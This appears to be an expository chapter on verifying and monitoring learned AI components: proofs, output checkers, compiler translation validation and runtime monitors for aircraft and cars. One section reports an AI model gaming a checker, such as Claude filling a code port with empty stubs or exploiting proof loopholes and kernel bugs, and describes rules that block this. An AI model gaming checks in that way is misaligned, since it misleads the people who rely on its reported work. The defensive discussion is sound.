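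Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and proofs based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. It contributes many small errors with no obvious pattern, so the proof has to use the worst case for each, and the total quickly becomes large. A full-sized language model has many more layers in which such errors can add up, and nobody has a comparably complete explanation of one.

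### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think developers should demand proofs even for general-purpose AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group of 17 includes Sanjit Seshia, who had described how hard perception is to specify, and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. They argue that testing can't rule out rare or novel failures, and that a system capable of causing a catastrophe needs a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three parts:

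- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, or violates it with at most a stated probability, if the world model is right.

Bak and Tran's closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu has this structure on a small scale. Its world model is the equations of flight plus simplifying assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders, and its specification is that the aircraft never collide.

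Under the proposal, an AI system could produce a plan or a control program with a proof that it is safe, and a small checker could reject it if the proof failed. This wouldn't necessarily require anyone to analyse billions of weights. Nobody would have to trust the AI system either, just as nobody has to trust a verifier that supplies a certificate. More capable AI would also help write the models and find the proofs. If events later contradicted the world model, a monitor could hand control to a simpler system.

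Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals "speculative". They think that keeping faults out of a system requires a thorough understanding of its context and workings, which they consider infeasible for learned components at present, so they prefer to rely on guards.

The world model attracts the most criticism. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give no strong guarantees about the physical world, because for most serious threats nobody has a detailed enough model or can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving that a new drug harms nobody, for instance, would require a model of the human body far beyond any that exists. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail through unanticipated interactions between parts that each met their requirements. A world model would probably omit the same interactions.

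Supporters can reply that a world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities it allows, not predict it. A model that allows more possibilities is easier to get right, but fewer actions can be proved safe under it. Suppose the model of a street allows a pedestrian to step out from behind a parked van five metres ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² is then guaranteed to stop in time only if it drives at no more than about 20 km/h. If the model excludes such pedestrians, the car can go faster, but the guarantee no longer covers them. For a general-purpose assistant, the possibilities include how people, companies and other software will respond, and allowing for all of them might make almost every useful action impossible to prove safe.

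Harm is also hard to define. Engineers can write down the voltage and frequency limits of an electricity grid, but there is no such formula for manipulation or bad medical advice. Supporters answer that a partial specification can still rule out particular disasters. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow job, but for a general-purpose system, a partial specification does not cover the harms that nobody thought to specify. A capable system may also satisfy the specification while defeating its purpose.

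The two sides agree more than the word "speculative" suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby's own guards compare a system's behaviour with a model of the world, often using ordinary calculations of speed and distance. The two sides disagree mainly about how far such models can extend beyond machines whose physics is already understood by engineers.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. The 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in specific fields such as running electricity grids. Engineers in such fields already have equations for the equipment and written safety limits, so success there would be little evidence that the approach would work for a general-purpose assistant.

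## Checking each output instead of the component

A system can safely use a component that nobody has proved correct if a reliable checker approves each answer before the system acts on it. The checker doesn't need the component's weights or training data, and it still works if developers retrain the component or get it from an untrusted supplier. A successful check shows only that this particular output is right.

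Checking each output works under two conditions. Checking an answer must be easier than producing it, because otherwise the checker could do the component's job. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct. The checker must also be able to evaluate the specification on a single output. Speech recognition fails this condition because no formula determines from a recording which words the speaker said. Program translation meets it because the original program defines what the new one may do, although the check can be hard.

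### Checkers that use random numbers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the theory of program checking in the late 1980s. Their checker receives a program and one input, and can also run the program on other inputs. It must approve the program's output for the given input if the program is correct on every input, and reject that output if it is wrong, with at most a tiny chance of error in each case. If the program is correct on the given input but wrong on another, the checker may approve or reject the output.

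One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Suppose a program reports that two graphs have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the first graph. A correct program will answer yes if the checker picked the first graph and no if it picked the second. But if the report was wrong and the two graphs have the same structure, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. If the checker repeats this test 20 times, a wrong report has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every round.

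Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a simpler check, for matrix multiplication, in 1977. Suppose a component claims that C is the product of the matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The checker fills a vector r with random zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the component outputs 13 instead of 12. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (6, 12) and the right side is (6, 13), so the checker finds the error. It also finds the error with r = (1, 1), but misses it with (1, 0) and (0, 0).

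If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row and column j. Multiplying that row by a random vector r of 0s and 1s gives a sum, and changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 adds d to that sum. At most one of those two values can make the sum zero, so each random vector misses the error with a probability of at most one half. Twenty independent vectors all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million.

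This bound holds for every A, B and C. Unlike a failure rate from random tests, it doesn't depend on an operational profile, because the randomness comes from the checker. Even an attacker who chooses the matrices and the wrong answer can't make that answer more likely to pass than the bound allows, as long as the checker then picks vectors the attacker can't predict.

The check also takes little computation. Each vector requires about 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary way of multiplying two matrices requires n³. With n = 10,000, checking with twenty vectors takes about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

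The argument relies on exact arithmetic, so a checker that uses floating point must allow small differences and may therefore accept small errors. The bound also applies to only one answer at a time. If a component could submit a million different wrong answers to the same problem, the probability that at least one would pass a check with 20 vectors could be as high as about 61%. Using 40 vectors reduces this maximum to about one in a million.

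### Validating a translation

For compilers, the same idea is called translation validation. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed it in 1998, and George Necula applied it to an optimising compiler in 2000. A compiler is a large program that changes constantly, so a proof that it always translates correctly would take a lot of work and soon be out of date. A validator compares each program with its translation and tries to prove that the translation refines the original, meaning that it does only what the original allows. This check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the translation, so it can also be used on a language model's output.

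Alive2 is the standard validator for LLVM, the compiler framework. It turns the old and new code fragments into a logical formula that is true for any input on which the new fragment does something the old one does not allow. An automatic solver then looks for such an input. LLVM developers use Alive2 to examine proposed optimisations before accepting them, but Liao and colleagues describe three limits:

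- The solver can run out of time. It converts arithmetic into circuits of individual bits, which become very large for multiplication and division. For example, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again can never give more than x. Alive2 failed to confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.
- Each proof covers one number size. A proof for 32-bit integers doesn't cover 64-bit ones, even if the same reasoning applies to both.
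- It checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. If the limit is ten, an error in the eleventh repetition goes unnoticed.

A person could avoid all three limits by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. But such proofs can be ten times as long as the code they verify. In September 2026, Liao and colleagues presented Trivet, which uses a language model to write the proofs instead.

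Trivet starts two attempts in parallel. In one, a program with no learned parts writes the theorem and the outline of a proof. It divides the proof into cases according to where the old fragment has undefined behaviour, and completes the easy cases itself. If the old fragment divides by zero, for instance, the new one may do anything, so there is nothing left to prove. The language model, GPT-5.5, then fills the remaining gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes.

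In the other attempt, the model gets five tries to propose specific inputs on which the new fragment might be wrong. Trivet calculates both results and turns a successful proposal into a Lean proof that the translation is invalid. The first attempt to produce a proof that the kernel accepts decides whether the translation is valid.

When code contains a loop, a general proof also requires the model to find a relation that stays true throughout the loop. One fragment in the evaluation divides n by a, then counts how often it can subtract b from the result. The optimised version divides n by a × b directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts at 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100 divided by 12, rounded down, is also 8. The relation here is that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still possible always equals the final answer. Lean can then check that one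 more subtraction preserves this relation, which covers any number of repetitions.

### What Trivet proved, and what it refuses

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid LLVM transformations. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. The remaining invalid transformation replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The results differ when n is zero and x is poison, LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value. The loop then returns 0 without using x, while the product is poison. The model didn't find this combination in its five tries, so Trivet gave no verdict.

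Alive2 can fully check 60 of the 148 cases, those with numbers of a fixed size and no loop, and it decided 49 of them. But the researchers had selected half of the 60 because they were hard for tools like Alive2. On the 15 easy valid cases, Alive2 took under a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it makes sense to run Alive2 first.

The model settled 147 cases with the outline and 121 when it had to write whole proofs from scratch. On the valid loop-free cases that it solved both ways, the outline cut the average cost from about $13 to $1.50.

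A model that revises its work until a checker accepts it may find a way to satisfy the checker without doing the job, as when Claude filled the Bun port with empty stubs. Trivet accepts a proof of correctness only if it meets four rules, each of which blocks a different cheat:

- **The kernel must accept the completed proof.** This blocks a convincing argument with a false step.
- **The proof must not contain `sorry` or `admit`.** These words mark an unfinished part, and Lean lets a file containing `sorry` through with only a warning. Without this rule, the model could leave the hard part out.
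- **The proof must use only Lean's standard axioms.** Otherwise, the model could declare the desired conclusion as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line.
- **The theorem and the definitions of both fragments must stay unchanged.** Otherwise, the model could prove something easier, such as that a fragment refines itself.

With these rules, a valid proof found on the model's hundredth attempt is as good as one found on the first, because, unlike a passed test suite, it covers every input the theorem allows.

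### From fragments to programs

Trivet handles only integer operations in short pieces of code with at most one simple loop. It doesn't cover memory or floating-point numbers, and real programs use both. Translating between languages adds another difficulty because C and Rust store the same data in different ways.

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used fixed rules to convert each original program into Rust. The result was almost unreadable but could serve as an oracle. A language model then wrote a readable version, and the tool requested new versions until one matched the oracle. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, 42% of 1,394 small programs passed a check of all inputs within set limits, compared with 1% for the model alone. As with Alive2, the check covered only a fixed number of loop repetitions.

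Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) removed that limit in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Their tool, R2C2, compiles the C program and its Rust translation into LLVM's intermediate language, so one set of rules defines what both programs do. AI agents then write a proof that the Rust version refines the C version, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the proof.

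One of their examples is a function that looks for duplicates in a list by copying it, sorting the copy and comparing neighbours. The C version stores the copy in an array on the stack, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, a record containing a length, a capacity and the address of the data. The proof relates both to the same abstract list. It shows that the lists match after copying and again after sorting, and that the two loops compare the same pair of neighbours at each step. The two versions therefore return the same answer for a list of any length.

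R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct. It failed on seven, all because of features it doesn't support, and reported counterexamples for 26. The researchers examined those 26 by hand and found that only three were real.

One of the three would be very hard to find by testing. The C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit integer, which can't hold values above about two billion. For a text of 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wraps around to 3, so the program processes only three characters. The Rust version makes an array of the same small size but tries to process the whole text, so it runs past the end of the array and stops with an error. Two older tools, including VERT, failed to find this case.

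In the other two, when the computer runs out of memory, the C version gets a null pointer from the allocation function, while the Rust version stops. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many developers would accept this, since Rust programs normally handle the problem this way.

The 23 false alarms came from comparing compiled code instead of source code. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behaviour, so a translation may do anything at that point. The compiler can turn this addition into one that wraps around to a negative number. R2C2 then requires the Rust program to match a result that C does not guarantee. Users therefore have to read each counterexample before concluding that the translation is wrong.

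The programs averaged 13 lines, and validating one took an average of 23 minutes and cost $2.91. The most expensive validation took over five and a half hours and cost $44. Validating the reading and writing functions of a 312-line image compression library took 12.6 and 7 hours respectively. The Zig code that Claude ported for Bun was about 1,700 times as long as that library, and much of it depends on files, networks and parallel work, which R2C2 supports barely or not at all.

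Proofs are easier for programs that have to be simple. eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, which loads them only after checking, among other things, that their execution is bounded. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate 115 real eBPF programs from C to Rust. Their tool follows the possible paths through both versions, using symbols in place of specific inputs, and uses a solver to check whether the return values, stored data or reported events can ever differ. It proved 109 translations equivalent, only partly proved three more, and could not analyze the remaining three because they were too complex.

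This comparison also exposed nine bugs in the original programs, eight of which their developers have since fixed. One program, filetop, copied 4,096 bytes for every file name, however short, which exposed nearby kernel memory to other software. An exact translation would have kept the leak. When the two versions differ, the tool uses a language model to judge which is at fault. If the model identifies the original as faulty, the tool stops and reports the bug. The final equivalence proof excludes executions that trigger these reported bugs, because a repaired program should behave differently there.

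For larger programs, developers still rely mainly on tests. Zhang, David and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, translated Go projects of up to 9,700 lines into Rust. On average, 73% of the functions reproduced the results recorded while the original project's tests ran. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, gave an AI agent whole C projects, and its translations passed hidden tests in 325 of 338 cases, though 128 of those cases were different configurations of one program. The researchers call the tests an imperfect proxy for correctness, which depends on what the original programmers intended.

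### Proving the rules of a translator

A compromise is to prove the reusable translation rules correct and test the translated program. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific software. A language model writes rules for turning pieces of Fortran into Python, along with Lean proofs about those rules, and an ordinary program applies the rules the same way every time. In the evaluation, ForTress translated 105,631 lines of Fortran, and the results were bit-for-bit identical on every test. Of its 188 records of checks on the rules, 121 contained a proof that a rule preserves the program's meaning, in some cases only under additional conditions.

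The benefit is clearest for an error that tests can easily miss. Fortran's rounding function ANINT turns 2.5 into 3, but the obvious Python replacement, `np.round`, which rounds halfway cases to the nearest even number, turns it into 2. The two agree on 1.5 and on every number that isn't halfway between two whole numbers, such as 2.25. In a widely used program for simulating materials, this mistake changed three results from −4 to 4. Lean confirmed that the rule was wrong, and the model wrote a corrected version with a proof.

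That proof is about exact real numbers, while the program uses floating point. Dai and colleagues mention another tempting replacement, which adds 0.5 and rounds down. In exact arithmetic, this works for every positive number, so it could be proved correct for positive real numbers. In floating point, adding 0.5 to a number just below 0.5 can give a sum that the computer rounds to 1, so the result is 1 instead of 0.

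### Models that prove their own answers

In the work on translation, proof is a separate step after the answer is produced. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues instead train a model both to produce an answer and to convince a verifier that it is correct. They call this a self-proving model.

Their main experiment used a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 30, and the model answers 6. It also supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 3, as its proof. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

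−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, which is also a common divisor, no proof would have worked, because the left side is a multiple of 6 for any choice of whole numbers and so can't equal 3.

After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model could prove more than half of its answers, and more than nine in ten when the examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation. The experiment is only a demonstration, because a short conventional program can find the divisor and the proof every time.

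The guarantee about the verifier is stronger than the one about the model. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, while the model's success rate in convincing it is an average over a distribution of inputs. If the inputs change, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier will not start accepting wrong ones.

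Checking each output this way requires a verifier that someone has designed and proved sound for the task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on such hand-crafted verifiers, and nobody has one for most of the work that people give to language models. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a second language model used as the verifier may accept a flawed argument or reject a good one when it is working near the limit of its ability. Its reliability then has to be measured on examples, which has the same problems as testing any learned component.

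### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A formal check changes what a reader has to verify. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. To trust a result without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument, because one false step can invalidate it. When there is a Lean proof, Lean's kernel checks the steps, but the mathematician still has to read the theorem and its definitions to see whether they express the manuscript's claim.

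For programs, too, a machine-checked proof of a translation still depends on the proof checker, the formal description of the programming language, and the statement proved.

The checker is usually the safest of these. The kernels of Lean and Rocq are small compared with the rest of each system, and many people have examined them. But a kernel bug would matter more than usual here, because a model that keeps trying until its proof is accepted might come across the bug and use it without anyone noticing. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

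The formal description of the language is a larger concern. R2C2 relies on a model of LLVM's instructions and memory, and on a program that reads compiled code into Rocq. It also relies on descriptions of 49 Rust library functions, which nobody has proved to match the real library. If one of these descriptions is wrong, Rocq can accept a proof that doesn't hold for the real library. The proof is also about compiled code, so it extends to the C source and the installed program only if the compilers made no mistakes. Dai and colleagues have human experts compare their descriptions of Fortran and Python with how the languages behave, but experts can overlook errors.

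The statement needs the same scrutiny as any other specification. For R2C2, the researchers decided by hand which inputs each program had to handle, such as only positive integers or text made of digits. The proof doesn't cover other inputs, so any code that calls the translated function has to respect the same limits. Even a perfect proof of refinement shows only that the new program behaves in ways the old one allowed. Dasu and colleagues note that their tool has no description of what a program is for, so it can't determine whether either version does what its author wanted.

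### The cost of rejected outputs

A sound checker blocks wrong answers, but it sometimes leaves the system without an answer. Suppose a component is right 95% of the time, and the checker can confirm 90% of its correct answers. The system receives a confirmed answer in 85.5% of cases. In the other 14.5%, it receives nothing, although the component was right in about two thirds of those cases.

R2C2 did not approve 33 of the 519 translations (6.4%), although it found a real difference in only three of them. A more precise checker would reject fewer correct translations, and when a translation is wrong, asking the model for another version often helps. A less strict checker would also reject fewer translations, but it could let errors through.

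How disruptive a rejection is depends on how soon the system needs an answer. A company that is moving from C to Rust can wait 23 minutes for a proof, and if the proof fails, it can keep running the C program while an engineer investigates. Live captions would be useless after such a delay. An aircraft steering along a taxiway needs a new position estimate within a fraction of a second, and it keeps moving if the checker rejects the estimate, so it needs another safe way to steer or stop.

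## Runtime monitors and fallback systems

Nobody can prove that one of TaxiNet's position estimates is right, because nobody has a formula that connects camera images with positions. Engineers can still look for signs that an estimate is wrong and prepare a safe response. A runtime monitor checks a component's inputs or outputs during operation and signals when the rest of the system should not rely on the component. A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the monitor signals.

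### Switching while recovery is possible

The usual way to combine a runtime monitor with a fallback system is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In the version Zheng and colleagues describe, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a verified safe controller takes over if a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The safe controller may only be able to stop the vehicle, which makes it much easier to verify.

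The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover, even if the learned controller does the worst thing it can in the meantime. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, and the fallback brakes with deceleration b. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres once the brakes act. But the monitor checks only at intervals, and the brakes need a moment to respond. Let t be the longest possible time from one check, through the next, until the brakes act, and let a be the car's hardest acceleration. In that time, the car could travel vt + at²/2 metres and reach a speed of v + at. The monitor can therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if

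d > vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the car could travel 7.75 metres before braking and then need 21.3 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch when the obstacle is 29.1 metres away. The braking distance from 15 m/s is only 18.75 metres, but if the monitor switched at that distance, the car could hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h. On a wet road, where b might be 4 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at almost 40 metres.

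A full switch is sometimes unnecessary. With the obstacle 28 metres away on a dry road, the rule requires braking because the learned controller might accelerate. If the car only kept its speed, it would need 26.25 metres, so forbidding acceleration would be enough. A shield checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones, such as acceleration in this case. When the system's state is uncertain, a shield can be set to permit only actions that would be safe in every state in a conformal prediction set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) includes a case study in which a small simulated robot uses a camera to follow a taxiway's centre line.

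All of this assumes that the monitor has a value for d. If the system that measures d misses the obstacle, the monitor cannot apply the rule.

### What a monitor can watch

Monitors for perception differ in the evidence they use:

- The input. A monitor can reject images that are darker or blurrier than the training images. Since it doesn't consider how the network will respond, it also rejects unusual images that the network would have handled, and accepts ordinary-looking ones that the network gets wrong.
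- The network's own uncertainty. A monitor can use a confidence score, or compare values inside the network with those from earlier correct answers. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing network with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, meaning that they match how large its errors tend to be. Without such calibration, a network can be confident and wrong.
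- Agreement with another sensor or model. If the camera and satellite navigation put the aircraft in different places, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree, they could still share an error.
- Physical plausibility. An aircraft can't jump five metres sideways between two images, and a pedestrian can't vanish from the middle of the road. A steady error passes this kind of check.
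- Safety limits on the final action or its result. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this and steer the aircraft back, whatever caused the learned controller to stray.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The position monitor checked that the aircraft was within the range of positions and angles the network was designed for. The appearance monitor rejected images with extreme values of four simple properties, such as brightness. The internal monitor compared values computed near the network's output with those from correct detections in training.

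The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard for locating the runway.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

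If a monitor had rejected images at random, the network would have been wrong on about 20% of the rejected images. The figure was barely higher for the appearance and position monitors. This comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject every image from outside the permitted range, even those the network gets right. Only the internal monitor was clearly better than chance. With all three in use, the system rejected 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of the rest. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

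The researchers then degraded the images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness, none of which they had used to tune the monitors. Under heavy noise, the appearance monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Under moderate "frosted" blur, it caught about 16% of the errors. The internal monitor, under heavy noise, rejected 46% of the network's correct answers but only 6% of its wrong ones. One likely reason is that it examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing.

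A monitor for pedestrian detection did much better, at least in a driving simulator. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required a network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. Their monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of those 29, glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area.

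In both failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a rule that forbids classifying a pedestrian as a statue. But their formula depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian, which the monitor can't know on the road. The 94% detection rate is also inflated, because the researchers counted failures using the same requirement that the monitor checks.

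### Keeping an aircraft on the centre line

The runway system is a good test of these ideas because several groups have looked for its failures. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), from NASA's Ames Research Center, examines a system of the same design as TaxiNet. It estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on the right wing.

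Each simulated trip down the runway took about three minutes, so trying every combination of conditions was impossible. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next trips, concentrating on the boundary between conditions where the system worked and those where it failed. They counted a trip as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet (12 metres) from the centre line, about eight times the 1.5 metres that Boeing required of TaxiNet.

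Time of day had the largest effect. One network, trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., did best around midday and worse in the dim light of early morning. After 2 p.m. the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera, and the system almost stopped working. Fremont and colleagues had also found that shadows interfered with TaxiNet.

The researchers simulated dirt on the lens by covering part of the image with a black rectangle, which they moved to different positions. One network performed very well with the dirt in most positions but failed with it in a few critical ones. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to where the dirt was. The aircraft's starting position and direction also affected whether it stayed within the limit.

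He and Schumann turned these findings into 28 rules for a conventional monitoring program, which reads the system's signals about once a second. Some of the rules are:

- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- The brightness and blurriness of the image must stay within set limits.
- The network's estimates must not jump around or stay frozen.
- If dirt appears in an area that is critical for the first network, the second must take over.
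- An aircraft already near the edge of the runway must not keep pointing outwards for more than, for example, 10 seconds.

If neither network meets its requirements, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback controller. A separate rule limits how often it may switch, because constant switching could endanger the aircraft.

Some of the limits look generous. The time rule allows half an hour of operation after 2 p.m., when performance had already dropped. The researchers tolerate short violations of most rules because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms, but this delay leaves less room to recover. At 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), an aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centre line moves 4.4 metres sideways in 10 seconds. In an earlier version of the NASA study, He and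 Schumann propose a better approach for such cases, which is to predict the aircraft's future state and switch to the fallback before it becomes unsafe.

The rules would clearly catch some of the known failures. For example, a clock is enough to keep the system from running at 3 p.m. But He and Schumann don't report how many failures the monitor caught in operation or how many false alarms it raised, so their study can't show how well the monitor would handle a failure that nobody had found in advance.

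Other studies suggest what such failures might be. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, the aircraft using TaxiNet left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs. It veered off when it started near an intersection with another runway, where the markings TaxiNet relied on were obscured. An image of an intersection can be bright and sharp, so checks on brightness and blur would not have helped. After the researchers retrained the network with extra images from around the intersection, the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there.

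*SAVER* (2024) tested the effect of random noise in every pixel. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres to one side of the line, pointing 10 degrees off course. After taxiing 100 metres, it had a less than 90% chance of being within 1 metre of the line.

Engineers can also derive monitoring rules without first finding failures. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates the conditions its estimates must meet for the rest of the taxiing system to stay safe. One safety property is that the aircraft never points more than 35 degrees from the centre line. A related paper, *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*, proposes checking these conditions in operation, which would guarantee safety. The guarantee depends on a simplified model in which the aircraft moves between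 a limited number of positions and directions.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, demonstrated a complete monitor and fallback on Boeing's taxiing system. Its paper, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), lists two aims: keeping the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. The design uses several different monitors, all based on conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. The company reports that the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe when the network had a simulated defect. The test shows that the switch to the fallback works, but it doesn't measure how many real failures the monitors would catch, because the engineers chose the defect themselves.

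### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses, and its monitor misses 1% of the failures. The system then has one unflagged failure in 100,000 uses. But if the monitor can't detect half of the failures because of their kind, the rate of unflagged failures is at least one in 2,000, however well the monitor detects the other half.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, testers need a sample of about 300 failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component fails once per 1,000 uses, collecting that sample takes about 300,000 uses. Somebody also has to check the component's output on each of those uses, because a missed failure raises no alarm.

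If that check finds no unflagged failure in 300,000 uses, the same rule (three divided by the number of tests) already shows that unflagged failures occur less than once in 100,000 uses. This claim doesn't require measuring the component's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate separately, so the separate measurements save no testing. They help only if the tester can produce failures faster than by waiting for them, for example with simulated glare. The miss rate then applies to failures like the simulated ones, and the tester needs some other reason to think that failures in service will be similar.

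Yang and Wang produced their 31 failures this way, about a tenth of the number needed. The monitor missed two of the 31, so its true miss rate could be as high as 19% at the same level of confidence.

Monitors can also raise many false alarms. If a monitor flags 1% of correct outputs and the component fails once in 1,000 uses, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds. The fallback therefore has to be safe to use often, or the monitor has to wait for several warnings in a row, which delays the switch to the fallback.

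### Shared blind spots and layers of guards

Engineers at Collins Aerospace asked whether anyone can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. This doubt is the main objection to using them for perception, because detecting a missed pedestrian may require a second learned network, which may miss the same people.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. Suppose a guard checks a self-driving car's planned actions against the primary system's model of the road. If the primary system missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't in that model, and the guard will approve driving into them even if engineers have proved the guard's logic correct.

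Giving the guard its own sensors or its own network helps, but nobody can say by how much. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. But if one in a hundred of the first system's failures comes from a scene that also makes the second fail, they fail together at least once in a million uses. As with separately written programs, testing can't feasibly confirm independence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some scenes are hard for any system, and they doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise self-driving taxi.

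Their answer is to use several layers of guards, the last of which is a conventional system that engineers can fully assure. Nuclear power stations already work this way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions start to leave a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if they move too far outside it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety requirement. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

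A self-driving car could have a learned driving system, a second learned system that handles only safety, and conventional emergency braking. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The safety system, which treats every object as something to avoid, could change lanes well before the car reaches it. If the safety system fails, the emergency system would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. The learned systems therefore don't need strong assurance, as long as they keep emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

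This reply works only if the last layer can deal with every serious hazard, and emergency braking can't. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, many of which a forward-looking brake would not prevent. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing automatic brakes had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at intersections. A more sensitive guard would catch more hazards but would also brake for more harmless objects. The driving system would then have to avoid safe manoeuvres likely to trigger the brakes.

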